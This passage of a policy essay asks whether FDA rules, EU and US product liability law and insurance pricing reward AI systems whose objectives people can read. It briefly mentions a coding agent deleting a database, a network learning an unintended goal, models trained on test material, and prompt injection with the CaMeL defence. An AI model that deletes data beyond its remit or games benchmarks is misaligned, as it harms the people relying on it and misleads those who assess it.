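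The researchers also compared the network's doses with those of the original algorithm. The difference was less than 0.032 units in 99% of cases, and there was no difference when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. In the invented example above, 0.032 units would change glucose by little more than 1 mg/dL. If AIDANET doses every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day.

This comparison suggests that engineers can keep some of the benefits of a readable objective after a network starts controlling the dosing. They write and edit the cost function, use it to generate training examples, and measure how closely the network follows it. Unlike the table in ACAS X, the network only approximates the original calculation, so engineers have to test for cases where the two disagree.

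Kovatchev also hopes that a network could learn from its wearer's data. That might improve treatment, but it would weaken this check, because a difference between the adapted network and the original controller could be either an improvement or a fault.

The university says the network needs more research before patients can use it routinely. The FDA's controller class would not exclude the network, and a manufacturer would have a good argument for substantial equivalence if the network closely reproduced an existing controller's doses.

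### The Cures Act exemption

One US law does reward inspectability directly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees it from FDA review. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
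3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the fourth condition. The developer should state which patient data the software uses and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details, including any missing data. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may meet the condition in another way.

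In one FDA example, software that matches a patient with kidney failure to treatment options in a published guideline can be exempt from device regulation if it shows how the patient meets the guideline's criteria. In another, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. It still counts as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the datasets or the main variables behind each recommendation.

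The developer of the mammogram program could fix all three faults without giving the program a readable objective. The FDA lists machine learning as an acceptable method if the developer describes it adequately. A doctor can check a recommendation against the patient's record and the published evidence without knowing the network's learned objective. The law therefore favors programs whose recommendations a professional can check, which is a weaker requirement than having an objective that people can read and edit.

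The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law. Under the new version, the FDA won't enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still doesn't qualify, but the FDA now bases this on the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the reasoning. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment and that its commissioner presented them as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

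The exemption can be valuable where it applies. Suppose a hospital pays $1,000 a year for each doctor who uses a program, and a rival program must spend $2 million on FDA review. If each program has 10,000 users and the rival spreads that cost over one year, the exempt program saves $200 per user and can bear a 20% penalty. With 100,000 users each, the break-even penalty falls to 2%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is the same as for robotaxi certification.

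The exemption for clinical decision support software does not cover insulin controllers, however readable they are. They use continuous glucose readings, which the FDA counts as a pattern, they act for patients instead of advising a professional, and their decisions are urgent. Even a simple calculator that tells a patient how much insulin to take before a meal is still regulated as a device.

### More than 1,600 AI devices

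The first condition also excludes software that reads X-rays and other scans, the area where medical AI has spread furthest. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology's share at 76%. The list doesn't show how many of these devices are opaque neural networks, but such networks have displaced hand-written rules most clearly in image analysis.

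FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* calculated that 96% of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices then on the FDA's list had come through 510(k), the same route as the newer insulin controllers. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the FDA describes its assessment as a focused review of overall safety and effectiveness that also considers whether the study population was diverse enough. A company can pass this review by showing how well its software performs, without showing how the software reaches its answers.

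As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or runs on a large language model, The Medical Futurist reports. A company can use scans with known diagnoses to test a program that looks for one kind of tumour, but a chatbot that may receive any medical question is much harder to test. The absence of such devices is what we would expect if the FDA's process favours products with a narrow, testable purpose, though it may also reflect what companies have chosen to submit.

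The process also used to favour products that stay the same, because a significant change to a device can require a new submission. This put neural networks at a disadvantage, because companies often want to retrain them on new data. Since December 2022, US law has let a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will test them and manage the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

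These plans reduce what a readable design might have saved by needing fewer re-approvals. Companies still can't retrain freely, because a change outside the plan needs review. A controller that kept learning from its wearer would need a plan that limited what it could learn and included tests against those limits.

### What the FDA's rules protected

FDA review does not seem to strongly favour readable objectives, since neural networks are common in radiology, which the agency regulates. Nobody can write a good formula for what a tumour looks like. Model-predictive control has lasted in insulin delivery, where engineers can write down most of what matters as a glucose range and a dose. The size of the performance penalty explains this difference between the two fields better than regulation does.

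The comparison is imperfect because most of the authorised networks advise a doctor, while an insulin controller acts by itself. The FDA might demand much more from a network that gave a drug without supervision. It has authorised at least one network that works without a specialist. That network, LumineticsCore, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and IntuitionLabs lists it among the landmark clearances. But its output is a referral, and a wrong referral does less immediate harm than a wrong dose of insulin.

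Regulation may still have helped readable controllers indirectly. They were on the market first, so companies have to show that new controllers are equivalent to them, and a company with an approved product has little reason to replace it with a network that performs no better. That advantage could disappear if a network produced clearly better results in a large trial. The company would then have a way to sell the network under the FDA's rules, which would not require it to keep a readable objective.

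## Does liability law reward an objective that can be read?

A company that has satisfied its regulators can still lose in court when its product injures someone. In the hypothetical robotaxi example, lower liability costs alone covered a performance penalty of 1%, but a readable design might not reduce those costs in real courts. A readable objective helps a company prove that its product was not at fault, but if the product was at fault, the same objective helps the injured person's lawyer just as much.

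### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The best legal argument for readable designs comes from the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

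Articles 9 and 10 set out how a victim proves a defect. Suppose a driverless delivery van hits a cyclist, Anna, while overtaking her, and she sues the manufacturer. The table compares her claim against an end-to-end van with her claim against a van whose objective can be read.

| Step | End-to-end van | Readable van |
|---|---|---|
| Anna shows that her claim is plausible (Article 9) | A video shows the van passing too close | The same video |
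| The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence (Article 9) | Sensor logs, test results, training data and the training reward | Sensor logs, test results, the cost function and the score of each path the van considered |
| The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withheld evidence, the van broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or it obviously malfunctioned (Article 10(2)) | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts |
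| Otherwise, the court asks whether proof is excessively difficult (Article 10(4)) | Probably yes, because nobody can fully explain the network's choice | Perhaps not, because an expert can recalculate the choice |
| Anna makes her case | She has to show only that a defect is likely | She has to prove the defect to the usual national standard |
| The manufacturer can rebut any presumption (Article 10(5)) | It shows that the van normally leaves enough room | It shows why the van chose that path |

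The two designs differ most in the fourth row. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text prepared for adoption, includes recitals that explain its articles. The recitals list machine learning among the things that can make a case technically complex. Under them, the victim does not have to explain how the AI system's characteristics make proof harder. If Anna establishes a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link.

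Making claims against opaque designs easier doesn't always leave readable ones better off. Suppose the vans are involved in 100 similar crashes, each with $1 million in damages, and design faults caused 60 of them. Nobody can tell which 60 if the van is end-to-end, so a defect is likely in each case. If the manufacturer can't rebut the presumption, it pays for all 100. The readable van's records show the cause of each crash, so its manufacturer pays for 60. Over a billion miles, the $40 million difference is 4 cents a mile, which would cover a 2% penalty on a $2.00 fare.

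If design faults caused only 40 of the crashes, a defect is no longer the likely cause of any single crash. The end-to-end manufacturer then pays nothing, while the manufacturer with readable records pays for 40. Real evidence would rarely be as uninformative as the first van's or as conclusive as the second's. Even so, readable records should save a manufacturer money when a design fault would otherwise seem the likely cause of its crashes, and cost it money when it would not.

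Another provision may favour opaque designs, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The maker of an end-to-end van might argue that nobody yet knows how to find such a fault inside a network. The maker of a readable van could hardly argue this about its cost function, since Knox and colleagues found faults in driving rewards by arithmetic. The end-to-end maker's argument might still fail, because road tests could have exposed the fault. The European Union's recitals also hold a manufacturer responsible for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

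Anna also cannot win just by pointing to another company's safer van with a readable objective. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

The directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer count, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve of the 27 member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline. Where a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot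 enforce the directive against a private company.

National laws may also differ in how they treat opaque designs. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Finland also excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damaged property, lost data and the losses that result. A company that loses money because an AI agent signed a bad contract gets nothing under it. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people suing under national fault rules by requiring disclosure about high-risk AI systems and making causation easier to prove. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist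 allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The reasonable alternative design

American product liability is mostly state law, and many states ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, quotes Florida's version, which requires the injured person to show that another design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

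In principle, a good readable design could therefore make an opaque one defective. Suppose a readable planner would cost riders 4 cents a mile in slower trips but prevent crashes that cost 5 cents a mile. A jury could find an end-to-end car defective for not using that planner. This argument becomes easier to make as the performance penalty shrinks, and the penalty is already close to zero in routine simulated traffic.

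The plaintiff would have to show that the readable planner would have made this crash less likely or less severe, which would be hard if the fault lay in the perception network. Florida also judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product, and a defendant could point out that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all let a network propose the car's path. Industry practice doesn't settle what is reasonable, but it influences juries. A plaintiff could hardly make this argument about general-purpose AI, because nobody has built a readable frontier model to offer as the alternative.

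Some plaintiffs don't need to show an alternative design. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, explains that Florida also lets them argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test depends on what the product did, so the product's architecture matters even less.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on a driving system concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

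In June 2025, in a lawsuit over a fatal Model S crash, Judge Beth Bloom let a jury hear claims that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and failed to warn of its risks. She dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and of misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The design claim survived partly because drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, including the two-lane road where the crash happened (Marquette Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

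In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

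Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In its brief, the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also cites Tesla v. Banner, a similar Autopilot case in which a Florida appeal court refused in 2025 to allow punitive damages because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

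The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists three alternative designs that the plaintiffs proposed: a geofence that would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching it, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None of these would have made the system's objective readable, and an end-to-end car could have all three. A geofence is a readable limit, much like an explicit checker. If the verdict survives, it will give carmakers a reason to add such limits, but hardly any reason to replace a network with a readable planner.

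### A price on injury that jurors can read

A cost function can also be evidence against the company that wrote it. The delivery-van formula gave collision risk and lost progress the same weight, 5. A plaintiff's lawyer could accurately tell the jury that the company considered a sure crash no worse than making no progress. NAVSIM's formula would look better in court, because an at-fault collision reduces the whole score to zero. But a planner that rejected every path with any risk of a collision could never drive, so engineers have to set a tolerance for that risk, which jurors could also read.

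The usual warning is the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1973, Ford sent regulators an analysis of a proposed rule on fuel leaks. Ford valued the benefit of the rule at $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. Fitting an $11 improvement to 12.5 million vehicles would have cost about $137 million, so by this analysis the rule was not worth adopting.

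The notorious analysis played a smaller role in the Pinto litigation than people often claim. In Grimshaw v. Ford, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in 1978, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Gary Schwartz, a legal scholar, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the analysis concerned rollovers across all American cars and light trucks, and that the Grimshaw jury never saw it. The jury did hear that Ford had known of cheap improvements and delayed them. The appeal court upheld the punitive damages partly because Ford had weighed lives against profits.

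Anderson v. General Motors is a better example, because the jurors did see the calculation. In a memo, a GM engineer had multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 and divided the result by 41 million cars, which gave about $2.40 per car. In 1999, the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and the judge cut this to about $1.1 billion. The case also involved badly burned children, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the memo influenced the jury.

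In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how potential jurors respond when a company compares the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. Nearly 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker whose design had led to fatal fires, and decided whether to award punitive damages and how much. Versions of the case differed in whether the company had done this analysis and in the value it placed on a life. Doing the analysis did not protect the company and tended to increase the damages. Companies that valued life more highly also tended to face larger awards, apparently because participants used the company's figure as a starting point for their own.

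If jurors treated the weights in a cost function the same way, an engineer who doubled the weight on collision risk might make the car safer but also increase the damages a jury awards. But Viscusi's participants answered a questionnaire alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors. The study also concerned punitive damages, whereas the EU directive provides for compensation, so the risk is mainly in the United States. The company in the experiment could have skipped the analysis, while every developer of a self-driving car must somehow set the trade-off between safety and delay.

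### Training rewards as evidence

End-to-end developers usually write a formula for training, and lawyers can read that too. Article 9 of the EU directive covers any relevant evidence the manufacturer has, which should include the training reward, test results and internal messages about both. Courts can require the manufacturer to present this material in an understandable form. They must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document, but secrecy does not automatically exempt a document from disclosure. Reed Smith warns companies that many EU countries don't protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

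American courts already order companies to hand over internal records before trial, though plaintiffs may have to fight for them. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family suing Tesla over their daughter's death asked a Florida court for sanctions that would end the case in their favour, claiming that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests. Under the EU directive, a court would presume a defect if a manufacturer failed to obey an order to disclose relevant evidence.

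Some training rewards would look worse in court than a cost function. A company would struggle to explain to a jury why it trained a car on one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised for scoring a crash higher than staying parked.

The developer of an end-to-end system still has one advantage. Its lawyers can dispute the link between the reward and the injury, because the reward was used to train the network, not to select the path that led to the crash, and the network may have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did. With a readable planner, the plaintiff's expert can show the jury the weights in its objective and the path they produced. The end-to-end developer's advantage may be small, because its lawyers would have to admit that the company can't say exactly why its car hit someone.

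### Proposals for stricter developer liability

Several politicians and scholars want AI developers to pay for more of the harm their systems cause. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules, Stanciuc reports. One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. As Stanciuc describes these proposals, liability would depend on what a model does or can do, not on how its developer built it.

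Gabriel Weil, a law professor, sets out a more detailed plan in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. Developers would then be liable for the kinds of harm that make the activity dangerous, however careful they had been.

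Under such a rule, plaintiffs would no longer have to prove a defect or propose a better design, so a readable design would lose any advantage it had in arguments over proof. It would save money only if it caused less harm, but those savings would be larger. If the new rule doubled liability costs in the robotaxi example, the savings would grow from 2 cents a mile to 4, enough to cover a penalty of 2% instead of 1%. If both designs caused equally expensive crashes, the savings would be zero under either rule.

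Weil also wants punitive damages to account for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. If a court would award $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected cost from those damages is $100 million, equal to the expected loss from the disaster.

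This part of the plan could reward a readable objective directly. If a developer convinced the court that its design halved the chance of disaster, the punitive damages would fall to $500 million. But the court would need evidence that being able to read the objective reduces the risk, and no one can check an estimate of one in a million against experience. A jury that distrusts companies for pricing lives might also react badly to a developer that presented such a calculation.

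The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article by the news site Transformer. As described there, the rule would cover both readable and opaque models. A readable objective might still matter in a dispute over whether an action was unintended, because it would record what the developer told the system to pursue.

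## Do insurers charge less for inspectable designs?

No insurer appears to offer a discount for a readable objective. Insurers reward good loss records, good test results and particular safeguards, and an end-to-end system can have all of these. Many companies pay a premium to an insurer, which covers damages up to an agreed limit. If insurers expected to pay out less on a readable design, its maker could start saving money before any court had ruled on it.

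### How a premium is built

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the number of claims it expects multiplied by their average cost. It adds a loading for uncertainty, because claims may exceed the estimate and it has to hold capital to pay them. It also adds expenses and profit.

In an invented example, an insurer expects an end-to-end robotaxi fleet to cause one claim per million miles at an average cost of $30,000, or 3 cents a mile. It thinks the true cost is equally likely to be 1 cent or 5 cents, so it adds half the standard deviation, 1 cent, for this uncertainty. Expenses and profit take up 20% of the premium, so the premium is (3 + 1) ÷ 0.8 = 5 cents a mile. Insuring more of these cars wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because they all run the same software.

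A readable objective would reduce the expected loss if engineers found a fault in the cost function and corrected it before it caused crashes. It could also reduce the loading even if it prevented no crashes. If the insurer's engineers could read the cost function and narrow the range to between 2.2 and 3.8 cents, the loading would fall to 0.4 cents.

| Effect of the readable objective | Expected loss per mile | Loading | Premium |
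|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0¢ | 1.0¢ | 5.00¢ |
| Fewer losses | 2.0¢ | 1.0¢ | 3.75¢ |
| Less uncertainty | 3.0¢ | 0.4¢ | 4.25¢ |
| Both | 2.0¢ | 0.4¢ | 3.00¢ |

With both effects, the company saves 2 cents a mile, as in the earlier robotaxi example. On a $2.00 fare, that offsets a 1% performance penalty. Even free insurance would offset only a 2.5% penalty. A discount would matter more for a product whose insurance is a larger share of its price.

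In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a pricing formula that includes a factor for the system's specifications, through which a readable objective could lower the premium. They want insurers to charge less for designs with strong guarantees. One of their examples is CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in text that an AI system reads. CaMeL separates the system's instructions from the data the system handles, so it can protect the system without recognising each attack.

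This is a recommendation, not a description of current prices, and the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. But there are precedents in other kinds of insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. On a premium of 5 cents a mile, a 40% change would be 2 cents and a 25% discount would be 1.25 cents.

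### Exclusions and specialist cover

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI but may have to pay for the harm it causes. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from such policies.

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for general liability policies. InterWest Insurance Services explains that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the third applies to liability for products and completed work. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. How widely insurers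 use these forms may not be clear until policies come up for renewal, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

A readable objective would probably not exempt a system from these exclusions. Verisk's definition, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A general-purpose assistant with a written cost function would still need trained networks to predict outcomes and produce text. A planner written entirely by hand would fall outside the definition, but only because it was not trained on data.

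Companies can buy some cover back from specialists. The reinsurer Munich Re and the AI insurance firm Armilla have sold performance guarantees, which pay out if a model does worse than promised. These guarantees depend on the model's measured performance, whatever its design. Other policies cover harm from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), data leaks or copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues put the highest coverage limits at $50 million.

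The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with audits against a standard called AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reports that auditors try to make an agent fail, hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously, and that the price of insurance is meant to reflect how safe the system is. To stay certified, an agent has to reach set scores in quarterly tests. The standard also prescribes some safeguards, such as filters that check whether an answer is supported by its sources. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has obtained both the certificate and insurance.

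These tests may be less independent than they look. Zeltser, a reviewer of the standard, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would cost the company money, because it would bear losses on the agents it certified.

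Trout and colleagues also list what underwriters, who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, should ask about an agent. The questions include whether it acts or only recommends, how much people supervise it, what it can access and which safeguards it has. None is about whether anyone can read its objective. The closest item is the "rule of two", which lets an agent do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make significant internal changes. Like an explicit checker, this rule lets people read the agent's limits but not its goal. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), another pricing proposal, likewise relies on an agent's observed behaviour, where it works and what its customers stand to lose.

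### Why benchmark scores don't give a price

Insurers' complaint that AI models are black boxes seems at first to favour readable designs. But what they mostly ask for is better testing.

Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, says that insurers need to understand how AI models behave in practice, and that current benchmarks will have to change a great deal to show this. He makes the point on the firm's website, where he introduces its June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*. The title refers to Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected partners, which kept most independent evaluators from accessing it.

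Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises the faults Gallagher Re found in AI benchmarks. Benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed questions but not the cost of a wrong answer. Developers increasingly train models on the test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. On some tests, the best scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish one model from another. Benchmarks also can't show whether many customers' systems would fail together.

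Suppose two agents each fail 50 of 1,000 tasks. The first agent's failures cost $10 each, or $500 in total. The second agent has 49 failures that cost $10 each and one that sends $100,000 to the wrong account. Both score 95%, but the second costs about 200 times as much to insure. If the second agent had a readable objective, an underwriter could check whether the objective penalised large payments enough. That check wouldn't help if the agent had misread the account number.

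Pocock warns in Mixides (2026), *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, that without independent tests insurers could be "loading for uncertainty rather than reflecting actual risk". He wants them to test models with realistic and hostile inputs, monitor models as they change, and measure how often they hallucinate and how consistently they decide. Reading a model's objective could also reduce this uncertainty, but insurers would need people able to judge the objective, while testing works on every design, inspectable or not.

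A readable design may have a clearer advantage after something goes wrong. Trout and colleagues note that without good records, a claims adjuster has little evidence beyond the customer's own account. They recommend logging inputs, outputs and the agent's actions, and doubt that tools for reading a network's internal workings will be practical for this soon. A readable planner's records can help or hurt a company in court, but they could also lower the insurer's expenses by making claims quicker to settle.

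### What a driving record is worth

Car insurers can measure losses, and their prices suggest that they care more about losses than design. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, according to a Waymo post quoted by Human Progress. Waymo (2024) reports these as reductions of 88% and 92%, measured against Swiss Re data from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

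The injury figure depends on just two claims, both still open when Waymo published the results. With so few claims, the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 72% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact. Even a 72% reduction would justify a much lower premium than a human driver pays, and an insurer could work that out without knowing anything about Waymo's software.

Such a record is harder to turn into a price for a new city or new software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examined 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Actuaries combine a city's own record with a wider average, and they call the weight on the city's own record its credibility. Jang's weights were only 0.12 to 0.46. If a city had four crashes per million miles and the wider average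 was six, a simple weighted average would give 5.8 at the lowest weight and 5.1 at the highest.

Every software release may change the risk, and a readable objective could help an insurer judge whether miles driven before the release still count. In the classical formula, the credibility weight given to a fleet's own record is w ÷ (w + K), where w is the miles driven and K is a constant that depends on how much risk varies. Suppose K is 100 million miles, and a fleet has driven 100 million miles before an update and 25 million since. If the insurer ignores everything before the update, the credibility weight is 0.2. If the company can show that the update changed only the planner's weight on passenger comfort, the insurer could reasonably count all 125 million miles, and the credibility weight would be 0.56. A company that had retrained its whole driving network would find this much harder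 to show. Retraining the perception network in a car with a readable planner would raise the same doubt.

Lemonade, an American insurer, has been less cautious about updates. In January 2026 it announced that it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50% whenever a Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was engaged, citing data that showed "significantly reduced risk", according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). Lemonade uses the car's own data to identify which miles the system drove. Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026) reports that Lemonade expects to cut rates further as Tesla releases new versions.

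An end-to-end system with no readable objective thus earned a larger discount than the 40% that nuclear insurers give for good engineering. But drivers supervise the system, so they deserve part of the credit, as Lemonade's president acknowledged in ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*. The discount is also a way to win customers, and it doesn't prove that the system halves the cost of crashes. Tesla's own insurance arm offers a smaller discount, according to Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*.

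A new company with a readable planner and no miles on the road would have no comparable driving record to show an insurer. Its readable objective would be most valuable then, when insurers add the most to the premium for uncertainty, and would matter less as the company and its end-to-end rivals built up their records.

### Steam boilers and nuclear reactors

Insurers have sometimes examined a machine's design before its owner had a loss. The best-known example is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, when boiler explosions were common in industry. Its policies included regular inspections for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves.

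Inspection worked because the causes of explosions were visible and engineers knew how they led to an explosion. The stress in a boiler's wall is roughly the steam pressure times the boiler's radius, divided by the wall's thickness. At a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the stress in a boiler with a radius of 24 inches and a wall 3/8 of an inch thick is 6,400 pounds per square inch. If rust halves the wall's thickness, the stress doubles. An inspector could measure the wall and tell the owner to lower the pressure or repair the boiler. Explosions were also frequent enough for the insurer to learn which faults mattered and whether its inspections saved more money than they cost.

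AI shares only some of these conditions. Small losses are becoming frequent, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy or a coding agent deleting a database, so insurers can learn from them. But nobody can calculate from a neural network's weights how close it is to failing. A cost function is easier to inspect. In the delivery-van example, an engineer could calculate exactly when the car's choice would change, but not how many crashes that would prevent, because this depends on the traffic and on what the car's perception misses. AI also changes faster than a boiler deteriorates, so an annual inspection would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months.

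Nuclear power suggests that insurers don't always need frequent losses to price risk. In the 1970s they had very little accident data, yet they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. An insurer they jointly owned backed it, and plants with good results got lower premiums. Serious incidents then declined sharply.

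The discount for reactors is the best precedent for a discount based on design, because insurers gave it without waiting for many accidents. But reactor engineers understood in physical detail how a plant fails, and a readable objective provides that kind of understanding for only one part of an AI system.

### Catastrophes that hit everyone at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through an AI failure. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If the failures are independent, it will almost never see more than 140 claims, so a reserve of $4 million on top of the expected $10 million is enough. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

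The expected loss is $1,000 per company in both cases, but the insurer needs $990 million in reserve in the second. If investors want 8% a year on that money, the premium before expenses rises from about $1,030 to about $8,900. The second case is a realistic worry because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide over 80% of the models that businesses access through an API, according to Trout and colleagues, who advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model for now.

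Making the objective readable wouldn't by itself remove this correlation. If thousands of companies used the same cost function, they would share its mistakes. Someone who found a mistake could correct it for all of them, but only if they found it before it did any damage.

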